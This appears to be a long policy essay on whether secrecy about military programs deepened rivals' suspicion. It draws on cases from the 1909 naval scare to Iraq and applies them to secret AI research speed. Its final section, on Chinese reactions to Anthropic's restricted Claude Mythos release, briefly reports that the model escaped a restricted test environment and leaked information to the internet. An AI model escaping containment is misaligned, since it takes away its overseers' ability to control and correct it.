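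A war game would need fewer people. Teams of former officials could play the same crisis several times against different opponents, some of whom announce their lead in AI while others hide it until a spy reports it. Researchers could record the teams' discussions to learn whether a team that sabotages a laboratory does so because it believes the other side wants dominance or because it doesn't want to take the chance. But each game would produce only one decision per team, and the players would know that their countries were not really at risk.

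## Historical cases in which secrecy deepened suspicion

Britain in 1909, the naval powers in 1938, the Soviet Union in the 1940s and the United States before 2003 each had to judge a secretive rival. Unlike players in a war game, they had their own security at stake, and historians can now read some of what their officials wrote in private. Secrecy made an existing suspicion worse in each case, but officials did not always conclude that the rival wanted dominance, and some thought it was weaker than it was.

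### The British naval scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made older ones nearly obsolete. Britain's large fleet of older ships now counted for less, so Germany had a better chance of catching up. Germany's plans were public, and a minister told the House of Commons that the German Fleet Laws called for 38 battleships and 20 armored cruisers by 1920 (Hansard, 1910). The pace of construction was harder to see. The German navy could spend money assigned to one ship on another, so its budget did not show how far along each ship was.

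A dreadnought's guns, gun mountings and armor took the longest to make. A manufacturer could stockpile them indoors before a shipyard laid the keel, and a foreign attaché who counted hulls would miss them. British officials had heard that Krupp, the main German producer of guns and armor, had greatly expanded its works. Some of these reports came from H. H. Mulliner, the head of a British arms company that stood to gain from new orders.

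Officials also learned that Germany was ordering ships early. According to The Spectator (1909), a British weekly, Germany had ordered four battleships from its 1909 program in autumn 1908. The keel of one was already in place, and the navy had ordered materials and weapons for the other three.

On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of Britain's navy, presented his budget and admitted that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building warships, The Spectator reported that week. Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts in April 1912 instead of 13. Britain expected to have 16 in 1911, according to a news report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. To finish four more by March 1912, Britain would have to order guns and armor in advance.

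The German ambassador told Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, that Germany was not speeding up its shipbuilding and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. The ambassador acknowledged that the navy had promised two contracts early, but said this was to get better prices. Grey passed this on to the Commons on 29 March, but treated it as a statement of Germany's current intentions, which could change. He had also suggested that each country's naval attachés visit the other's shipyards to check how far the ships had progressed, but Germany did not agree.

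German leaders kept British officers out to protect their fleet. They feared that Britain would destroy it before it was strong enough to fight, much as Britain had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 and seized the Danish fleet. Pride probably mattered too, since Kaiser Wilhelm II considered foreign interference with his navy an insult.

The scare was mostly about strength. The Taranaki Daily News (1909) reported that the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, and the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, both insisted that comparing the fleets did not mean relations were strained. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office had considered Germany's aims in a memorandum in January 1907. He wrote that Germany was either making a deliberate bid for dominance or expanding without any clear plan. He thought Britain did not need to decide which was true, because unplanned expansion could become just as dangerous.

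McKenna's budget provided for four large ships and allowed the government to order four more if necessary. Crowds demanded all eight at once. On 26 July, in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, the government committed itself to the extra four. By then it could also point to Austrian and Italian plans for dreadnoughts, so German secrecy was not its only reason. The next year's naval budget rose to £40.6 million from about £35 million (Hansard, 1910).

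The commissioning dates of the German ships show how far off the forecast was. The figures include battlecruisers, which both sides counted as dreadnoughts.

| | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|
| Britain's lower forecast for April 1912 | 13 |
| Britain's higher forecast for April 1912 | 17 |
| In service at the start of April 1912 | 9 |
| German assurance for the end of 1912 | 13 |
| In service at the end of 1912 | 13 |

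The assurance was accurate. Britain had mistaken Germany's ability to build faster for a decision to do so, as American officials did with Soviet missiles in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Ship counts alone cannot rule out that Germany planned to speed up and dropped the plan once Britain noticed. But Winston Churchill, who had opposed the extra ships in 1909 and took charge of the navy in 1911, later wrote in *The World Crisis* that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts.

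The British knew roughly how many ships Germany planned but had to guess how fast it was building them. A government that can estimate an AI laboratory's computing power but not its research speed has a similar problem. If nobody can check it, an honest assurance that research has not sped up may help as little as Germany's assurance about its shipbuilding did.

### Japan's refusal to answer in 1938

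In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan directly about the battleship plans it was keeping secret. The three countries had agreed in the London Naval Treaty of 1936 not to build battleships above 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the negotiations and was not bound by the limit, but an "escalator clause" allowed the signatories to exceed it if a country outside the treaty did.

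Japan's navy had given its reasons for secrecy more than a year earlier. In a telegram of December 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Joseph Grew reported the navy minister's view that publishing future plans would weaken Japan's defense and draw it into a ruinously expensive race. Naval attachés in Tokyo already thought that Japan might build ships of 50,000 tons to make existing battleships obsolete. The British also had information that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. The treaty limited guns to 14 inches, or to 16 if Japan did not accept that limit.

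Grew then used the first step of the unraveling argument. He wrote that if Japan intended to keep to 14-inch guns, it was obviously in Japan's interest to tell the American navy in good time. By the same logic, continued silence suggested that Japan had other plans.

The evidence grew over the next year. According to the naval weapons website NavWeaps, the American attaché reported in January 1938 that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons. The British, French and German attachés expected 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed the limit.

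On 5 February the three governments sent Japan notes asking for information. In the British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain stated that if Japan did not provide the information and assurances by 20 February, it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorized ships above the limit. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that the notes responded to "persistent and cumulative reports," according to Hansard (1938). Before the deadline, an editorial in the New Zealand Herald, *Japan's Naval Threat* (1938), found it significant that a Japanese official had scoffed at the request without denying the reports.

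Japan refused on 12 February. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, it considered the request unfair because the request implied that Japan was violating a treaty it had never signed. Japan said that it did not intend to menace other countries and that, with a smaller navy than Britain or the United States, it could not risk revealing its plans. It offered to discuss limits on the total size of navies instead. It also said that its refusal to supply information was no logical reason to assume it was building oversized ships.

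The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* predicted that Britain and the United States would assume the worst and build larger ships, which would force Japan to do the same whether it had planned to or not. It also mentioned semi-official hints from Tokyo that Japan had never meant to build such ships and only disliked how the question was put.

American officials were more careful in private. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records a disagreement over which article of the treaty to use. The navy preferred Article 25, which applied if a country outside the treaty had authorized, built or acquired an oversized ship. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the conference, objected that the United States could not certify that Japan had done so. He preferred Article 26, which applied when a change of circumstances affected a country's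 security.

Secretary of State Cordell Hull took Davis's side on 8 March in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938). He wrote that there was no completely convincing evidence of an oversized ship, but that Japan's refusal to provide information definitely affected American security. Hull therefore treated the refusal itself as a reason to act. The United States invoked the escalator clause at the end of March. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that France would stay within the limit unless another European power exceeded it. In the US State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938*, all three countries agreed to raise the limit to 45,000 tons.

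This is the closest historical case to a direct test of how governments interpret silence. But the attachés' reports had raised suspicion before Japan refused to answer, and the American navy wanted freedom to build larger ships, which the refusal also conveniently justified. The refusal had little to do with the overall size of the American buildup, because President Roosevelt had asked Congress for a larger navy in January, before the notes went out.

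The refusal probably did little to change opinions of Japan's aims either. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since July 1937, and its aircraft had sunk an American gunboat there in December. The clearest link between secrecy and aims came earlier. In a telegram about a planned approach to Japan in 1937, the US State Department noted that the British ambassador would call a refusal to accept the gun limit hard to reconcile with Japan's professions of friendship. That suggests distrust, but it is far from an accusation that Japan was seeking dominance.

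The suspicion about the ships was correct. Japan had started building the *Yamato* in November 1937, so the hints from Tokyo were false and the ship was not a response to the American decision to escalate. It displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, more than any of the attachés had estimated. A navy minister had told Japan's parliament in secret that without the treaties, Japan could build ships good enough to make up for its smaller fleet, and secrecy gave it a head start on those ships.

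The Japanese also gave the guns a false name, "special type 40 cm," which suggested a caliber of about 16 inches. In October 1942, American naval intelligence estimated that the ships displaced only 35,000 tons. In 1944, a photograph led experts to estimate at least 60,000 tons and 18-inch guns, but they still argued that such a ship would be impractical. So a government can suspect that its rival is hiding something and still underestimate it.

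### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1949

In 1940, American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers an atomic bomb, mainly to keep them from Germany. The Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, later kept its work secret from the Soviet Union too, although the Soviet Union was an American ally against Germany.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped to discover that uranium can split spontaneously. Early in 1942, he looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for responses to his work. He found almost nothing on fission, and the leading researchers had stopped publishing on it. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Flyorov wrote to Stalin that this silence was the best evidence of intense work abroad.

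Flyorov was right, and his reasoning was sound, because many scientists in an active field had stopped publishing at about the same time. But the silence began when American research was still small, so an equally clever reader in 1940 could have overestimated that research. Flyorov also drew a conclusion about American progress, not American aims. He wanted the Soviet Union to restart its own research before it fell too far behind.

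Stalin's government had direct evidence of the bomb project from its spies. In autumn 1941 Soviet agents obtained the conclusions of a secret British study, which found that a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the British project and then at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on technical details, including the design of the plutonium bomb. Stalin therefore knew about the project and knew that his allies were trying to hide it from him. The Soviet Union resumed its uranium research in late 1942 and appointed Igor Kurchatov to direct it in 1943, but the program remained small for the rest of the war.

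On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not mention that it was atomic. In Truman's account, Stalin said only that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. In memoirs published more than twenty years later, Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled that Stalin discussed the remark that evening with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Molotov thought the Americans were trying to get better terms in a deal, and Stalin said that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic bomb project, would have to work faster. If Zhukov's account is accurate, both men saw the remark as an attempt to gain bargaining power.

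The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had wanted the Western allies to tell Stalin much earlier. He argued that the Soviet Union had good physicists, so it would eventually build a bomb whatever its allies hid. If it learned of the project only when the bomb was ready, it would distrust them, and agreement on controlling the weapon would be far harder. Bohr thought that telling Stalin the project existed, without explaining how to build a bomb, would give away little and might build some trust. He put his case to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but that September they rejected it and agreed to have him watched in case he leaked information to the Russians.

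Telling Stalin about the bomb project was an even better trade-off than Bohr knew, because Stalin already knew the project existed. By announcing it, the Americans would have given away almost nothing and shown him that they were willing to share that information. But Stalin could not have known what they were still leaving out, and he would probably have wanted his own bomb anyway.

The timing of the Soviet response suggests that the bomb itself mattered more than the secrecy. Stalin knew about the secret American project for years without starting a program of comparable size. In August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he created a special committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, and gave the bomb the highest priority. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the first Soviet bomb, recalled that the government saw Hiroshima as atomic blackmail against the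 Soviet Union. By his account, the government inferred American aims from the use of the weapon rather than from the secrecy around it.

The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had few resources to spare while it was fighting Germany. But its distrust also continued after the United States published an official account of the Manhattan Project on 12 August 1945, although that account kept the design of a working bomb secret. In September, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, warned Truman that continuing to exclude the Soviet Union while negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet suspicion of American motives. Stimson was describing the effects of a monopoly, though, which can frighten a rival even when it is announced.

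The Soviet Union hid its own program too, and exaggerated its progress in public. Molotov claimed in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. American intelligence was not convinced, and in July 1949 still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American aircraft detected the radioactive debris, and within months Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. Concealment had kept the Americans calm until the test, but learning that their estimate was off by almost four years added to their alarm.

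### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required it to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared only part of what it had. That summer it secretly destroyed its weapons, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center announcement of a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Because no inspectors were present and records were poor, Iraq later had great difficulty proving that the weapons were gone.

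In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan. His defection forced Iraq to admit much more about its past weapons programs, especially the biological one. Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but this reassurance was less persuasive because his defection had confirmed that Iraq had lied.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why confessing did not end Iraq's troubles. Each new revelation made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam also had trouble controlling his subordinates. He ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995, but some officials continued to behave as if they had something to hide.

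Iraq was also hiding things other than weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw on captured recordings in which Saddam and his senior officials discussed whether accepting inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. The Special Security Office both concealed weapons programs and protected Saddam, so inspectors who investigated the concealment also learned about his protection. Almost all the obstructed visits involved that office, the presidential palaces or similar sites.

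The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, gave a different explanation. According to RFE/RL, its head, Charles Duelfer, testified that Saddam had deliberately created doubt about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran. Even many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe this account gets Saddam's motive for resisting inspections wrong. The pattern of obstructed sites supports them, but Saddam could have wanted to protect himself from American spies while also being glad that Iran was unsure.

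American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that these judgments rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its programs so well that analysts did not expect to see direct evidence. Some analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting his regime, but senior officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons.

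Analysts assumed that Iraq was skilled at concealment, which made it hard for them to discover their mistake. An analyst who is 80% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and thinks a search would miss them 60% of the time, should lower the estimate to about 71% after one empty search and 46% after three independent ones. If the analyst instead thinks each search would miss the weapons 95% of the time, three empty searches should lower the estimate only to 77%. A country with a reputation for excellent concealment therefore gains little by admitting inspectors. Iraq gave inspectors much better access after November 2002. They found no stockpiles, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

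Coe and Vaynman argue that permanent, very intrusive inspections would have satisfied the United States, and point out that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question. But the group worked in an occupied country after the regime had fallen, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved with Saddam still in power.

American officials were wrong about Iraq's weapons but partly right about its aims. Iraq had no stockpiles and had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's report, Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild the weapons later, though the group found no formal written plan for this. Suspicion about Saddam's aims continued after the report confirmed that the weapons were gone. President Bush still defended the invasion, and the Arms Control Association quotes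 him as saying that Saddam had retained "the means and the intent" to produce such weapons.

Historians still disagree about how much fear of Iraq's weapons caused the Iraq War. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into two schools. The security school argues that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists. The hegemony school argues that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, Iraq's secrecy made the war easier to justify but did much less to cause it.

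### What the cases share, and which cases are missing

Hostility came before the secrecy in three of the cases. Britain and Germany were already naval rivals in 1909, Japan was at war in China, and the United States had fought Iraq. The Soviet Union and the Western powers were wartime allies, but they had distrusted each other for more than twenty years. The suspicious government also feared something specific, such as faster shipbuilding, an oversized battleship or a hidden stockpile, and general secrecy would have worried it much less.

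The rivals had also refused to let others check on them. Germany did not open its shipyards, Japan would not answer the question, and Iraq obstructed inspectors. The atomic bomb project fits this pattern less well, since Stalin learned of it from spies and did not ask to inspect it. Likewise, an AI laboratory that keeps its research speed secret has not refused a check if no foreign government has asked for one.

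We cannot tell from these four cases whether hostility, a specific suspicion and a refused check make secrecy alarming. Somebody was alarmed in all four, so they do not show how often secrecy under the same conditions alarmed nobody. Suppose that rivals noticed 100 secret programs, became alarmed about 10 and ignored the rest. A historian who studied only those 10 would find alarm every time, although the true rate was 10%. If most of the 90 ignored programs also belonged to hostile states, hostility would not explain why the other 10 caused alarm.

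Archives make this bias worse. An analyst who notices a rival's silence but isn't alarmed by it has little reason to write a memo about it, but failures lead to inquiries that publish evidence, as the Iraq war did. A rival that never notices a secret also leaves no record of a reaction.

In a better study, researchers would start by listing every major weapons program that a group of states tried to hide over several decades. They would then search rivals' intelligence files for each program and count the cases in which the rival knew about the secrecy and did nothing. They would still miss any program that remains secret.

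## Historical cases in which secrecy was tolerated or disclosure caused the alarm

In the 1960s the US Navy secretly learned to follow Soviet missile submarines, and in the 1970s American companies began designing aircraft that radar could hardly detect. The Soviet Union found out about both and adapted its forces, but there is little sign that either discovery changed its view of American aims. Other programs, such as the first satellite and President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, alarmed the other side even though the governments behind them had announced them.

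### When a state gives up a secret

A way of breaking into an enemy's computers, unlike a tank with a better gun, may be worthless once the enemy learns of it and fixes the flaw. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, call such weapons clandestine capabilities and ask when a state would reveal one. Revealing it may deter a rival, but also lets the rival remove the weakness. A state that hides it can still use it in war, but the rival then underestimates the state's strength.

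A hidden weapon also can't deter anyone. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine, B-59, that carried a nuclear torpedo. The torpedo could not deter the Americans because they did not know it was there, according to a paper from the US Air Force's Air University.

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) expect states to reveal a capability when they have other ways of doing the same job and the rival would be slow to respond. They give one example of disclosure and one of secrecy. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviet government was lying. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and changing the communications system would have been expensive for the Soviets. The United States allegedly also had a program,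 CANOPY WING, for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed that weakness fairly easily, so the United States kept the program secret.

Their main evidence is the American effort to find Soviet missile submarines, which Long describes in the International Security podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s, tracking these submarines gave the United States a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get elsewhere. The United States also expected that the Soviets could easily counter the tracking if they learned of it. Both were reasons for secrecy, but John Walker, an American sailor who spied for the Soviet Union, gave the secret away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them.

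By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability and believed that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines, even if they knew they needed to. American admirals now discussed submarine detection openly, including before Congress. One former official said the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective.

The case fits the theory, but it is better evidence of American reasons than of Soviet perceptions. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that staying near home also suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defense, so Walker's information may not have been the only reason for the move. The later publicity could also have backfired. A country relies on its missile submarines to retaliate after an attack, and a rival that boasts that it can find them might appear to be preparing a first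 strike.

Green and Long see less value in revealing capabilities during a crisis, because the rival can back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu write in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that revealing capabilities may still make sense as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

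*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between Green and Long and two critics, discusses the risk that technology will spread. A rival that cannot counter a weapon may still copy it, and so may other countries. Green and Long's theory could count copying by the rival as a response, but its two conditions don't cover copying by other countries.

For research acceleration, copying also matters more than countermeasures. A rival that learns a laboratory is working twice as fast cannot switch off the speedup, but it could use the methods behind it. Holmes argues that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding the technical details. Anthropic did something similar when it let METR publish a speedup but not its causes.

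### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft return very little radar signal. The United States hid two of them, the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber, for years before putting them on display. Mahnken (2020) shows in *Selective Disclosure* that the Soviets learned of the stealth research almost at once from the American press. In June 1975, *Aviation Week* reported that a Pentagon agency was paying for designs of an aircraft that could escape radar. Later articles covered the contracts and the first test flights.

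On 22 August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The F-117 entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not show it to the public until 10 November 1988. The Pentagon displayed the B-2 twelve days later.

Domestic politics explains much of this timing. In 1980 the Carter administration was under attack for canceling another bomber, the B-1, and the stealth program would soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of announcing stealth to win votes, so it waited until just after the 1988 election. Some officers also considered the effect on Moscow. In 1982 the US Air Force's director of plans asked the research organization RAND how revealing hidden capabilities might strengthen deterrence.

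By the time of the display, the Soviets had known about stealth for 13 years but could not defeat it. In a 1988 assessment quoted by Green and Long, the CIA concluded that this knowledge had helped the Soviets anticipate threats and perhaps direct their research, but found no evidence of a working countermeasure. The United States had also reportedly fed the Soviets false technical information.

After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air defense budget by 8% a year, according to Mahnken. If the increase began soon after 1983, the display in 1988 cannot have caused it. The secrecy is also an unlikely cause, because the Soviets already knew that stealth aircraft were coming. But they had spent heavily on air defense for decades, and the United States was also deploying cruise missiles and a revived B-1, so the F-117 itself may explain only part of the increase.

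Some members of the US Congress did suspect that the Pentagon was using secrecy about the B-2 to avoid scrutiny. In response, the Air Force published the bomber's overall cost in June 1986.

It is harder to know whether Soviet leaders considered the secrecy hostile. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Leaders who already feared such an attack could hardly have thought much worse of the United States for hiding an aircraft.

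### Sputnik

The Soviet Union had said since 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, and a Soviet magazine had published details of its radio signals in advance. American intelligence estimated in March 1957 that the launch could come that year. Sputnik still alarmed much of the American public when it went into orbit on 4 October 1957.

The launch frightened people because of the rocket. In August the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), but many in the West doubted the claim. A rocket that could put an 84-kilogram satellite into orbit made both the claim and the prospect of a nuclear attack on American cities much easier to believe.

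In January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the Senate, told his colleagues that control of space meant control of the world, a claim about what the technology might make possible. American officials had already concluded in NSC 68, a secret policy paper from 1950, that the Soviet Union wanted to impose its absolute authority on the rest of the world. Sputnik made the Soviet Union look more capable of achieving that aim, but gave officials no new evidence that it had the aim.

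President Eisenhower was calmer. Five days after the launch, he told reporters that the satellite itself did not increase his concern about the country's security. Unlike the public, he had seen secret photographs of Soviet bases taken by U-2 spy planes. At a White House meeting that week, a defense official suggested that the Soviets had done the United States a favor, because sending their satellite over other countries would make it harder for them to object when American spy satellites did the same.

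The United States responded mostly with more research and money. In 1958 it founded NASA and a military research agency, expanded funding for science education and accelerated its missile programs. The announcement sped up the competition, as in models where rivals race harder after learning about each other's progress.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In a televised address on 23 March 1983, President Reagan called for research into defenses that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. This research effort became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan said the United States sought neither military superiority nor political advantage, but he acknowledged that defenses combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive.

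The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded in the newspaper *Pravda* four days later. He said the United States was also improving its offensive missiles, so its real purpose was to be able to strike first without fear of retaliation. He called the plan a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. His response came very close to accusing the United States of seeking dominance, over a program that Reagan had just announced publicly.

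A shield could seem offensive because it is much more useful to a country that strikes first, whatever the president says about its purpose. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and the American shield stops 90% of those it faces. If the Soviets attack first, 100 get through, enough to destroy the United States. If the Americans attack first and destroy 900, the Soviets can fire only 100 in return, and ten get through.

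Reagan tried to ease this fear by offering to share the technology. When he repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. The summit ended without an agreement because Reagan refused to confine SDI research to the laboratory.

Soviet leaders also worried privately about the expense. Shortly before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race. But Soviet scientists argued that fairly cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Doubts about whether the shield would work probably did more to ease Soviet fears than Reagan's assurances about its purpose.

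A government can also announce a program and still lie about it. The Pentagon's Homing Overlay Experiment tested missile interceptors in 1983 and 1984. According to Mahnken, its staff planned to blow up the target if an interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would think it had scored a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, which succeeded, the staff removed the explosives but illuminated the target to make it easier to find. The deception was first meant to mislead the Soviets about American progress, and later to make them waste money on a response.

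American missile defense still worries Russia and China despite American reassurances. In a 2025 article summarized by the Clements Center (2025) at the University of Texas, Jaganath Sankaran attributes their concern to the accumulation of American technology and a persistent fear of technological surprise. If he is right, an accurate account of today's program would only partly reassure them, because they also worry about what it might become.

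### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Sputnik had shown that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but not how many it was building. Soviet leaders kept the number secret while boasting about it. In November 1959 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could say this when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev answered that what mattered was that the Americans believed it, because that would prevent an attack.

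The Soviets had tried something similar before. As Mahnken recounts, at an air show in 1955 they flew their small fleet of M-4 bombers in a way that made it appear much larger. The missile claims were more credible after Sputnik, and many Americans came to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. American intelligence revised its estimates several times:

| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
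|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at that time |
| Actual number in 1961, from later evidence | about 4–6 |

The early estimates assumed that the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could. But it had decided to deploy very few of its first ICBMs, which were huge, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for better ones. U-2 flights found no large deployment, but they had covered only part of the country when the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960 and Eisenhower ended the flights.

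That August the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites. A single mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights together. But clouds and gaps in coverage meant the photographs could have missed some bases, and the estimate stayed high until new photographs in the summer of 1961 showed that most of the suspected sites had no missiles. The photographs were persuasive because each missile needed a large launch pad with a railway line, which was hard to hide.

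In October 1961 the Kennedy administration let the Soviets know that it had discovered their weakness. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, said in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing an attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. He did not mention the satellites. Holmes recommends this kind of partial disclosure, and it made Khrushchev's bluff useless, but it may also have made him more anxious. The next year he sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to offset the American lead.

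Soviet secrecy and boasting reinforced each other. Nobody would have believed the boasts if the Soviets had let Americans see their bases. The estimates might still have been high without the boasts, since the December 1957 figure came after the ICBM test and Sputnik but before Khrushchev's most extravagant claims. To American politicians, the boasts also seemed to confirm a threat that had been uncertain. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the gap had turned out to be imaginary.

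### What separates these cases from the harmful ones

Hostility cannot explain why secrecy did more harm in some cases than in others, because the Soviet Union and the United States were enemies throughout the cases above. Refusal to be checked is a more plausible explanation. Germany kept British officers out of its shipyards in 1909, Japan refused to answer in 1938, and Iraq obstructed inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. But the Soviets never formally asked to inspect American submarine detection or stealth aircraft, so the United States had no request to refuse.

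The Soviets may not have asked because they had other ways to find out. They had Walker inside the US Navy and could read about stealth in a magazine. A rival that can learn the main facts for itself has less need to speculate about what the silence means. But it can still misread what it sees. A study by IDA, an American research institute, found that each side in the Cold War watched the other's nuclear exercises but misjudged its capabilities and intentions.

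Sputnik and SDI show that a program can cause alarm without secrecy or a refusal to allow checks. Both raised the possibility that one side would become able to attack the other's homeland without suffering equal damage in return. Stealth aircraft were less threatening in this respect, because a bomber that evaded Soviet radar would not have stopped the Soviet Union from retaliating with missiles. Submarine tracking fits this pattern less well, since it threatened part of the Soviet ability to retaliate but is not known to have caused comparable alarm.

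The comparison includes too few cases to establish that a refused check determines whether secrecy deepens suspicion. Excluding the atomic bomb, where the weapon itself seems to have mattered more than the secrecy, secrecy deepened suspicion in four cases and apparently did not in two. A refused check occurred in exactly those four. A condition that occurred in four of the six cases at random would match this pattern one time in 15. But a historian could easily think of ten such conditions, and if they were unrelated, the chance that at least one would match is about 50%.

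Both tolerated cases also involved the Soviet Union observing an American program, while Britain or the United States was the suspicious side in all four harmful cases. Historians have access to far more of the private writing of British and American officials than of Soviet officials, so Soviet leaders may have been more disturbed by American secrecy than the available documents show.

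## How the United States and China have read each other's restricted AI work

Public evidence of how the American and Chinese governments see each other's AI work comes mainly from speeches, editorials, a few articles signed by officials, and some remarks by unnamed officials. The best-documented dispute concerns Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced but kept from most users. Because Anthropic never hid Mythos, the dispute is better evidence of how a rival reacts to being shut out than of how it reacts to concealment.

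### The release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos*, the ChinaTalk newsletter's collection of Chinese reactions, the company said the model was exceptionally good at cybersecurity, partly as a side effect of general improvements. Mythos had found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media software library. It had also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the internet.

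Anthropic did not offer the model to the public but gave a limited version to organizations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase for defensive work, through a program called Project Glasswing. None of the partners it named was Chinese, and Claude was already officially unavailable in China.

ChinaTalk found few observers in Chinese technology media who doubted Anthropic's claims, even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because of the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A pseudonymous writer for GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended the restricted release. The writer argued that publicizing the threat would push others to improve their defenses, whereas letting people use the ability could set off a chain of disasters. The writer added that nobody yet knew whether Anthropic had judged correctly.

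Other commentators suspected a business motive. Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic selling protection against cyberattacks to companies that shared its values, with priority for those that paid most. Cyber Zen Heart, an influencer account, thought Anthropic was truly concerned about safety but also interested in high prices, since Mythos would cost about two-thirds more than the company's previous top model. The account also noted that Anthropic was withholding the model while "telling you exactly how strong that model is".

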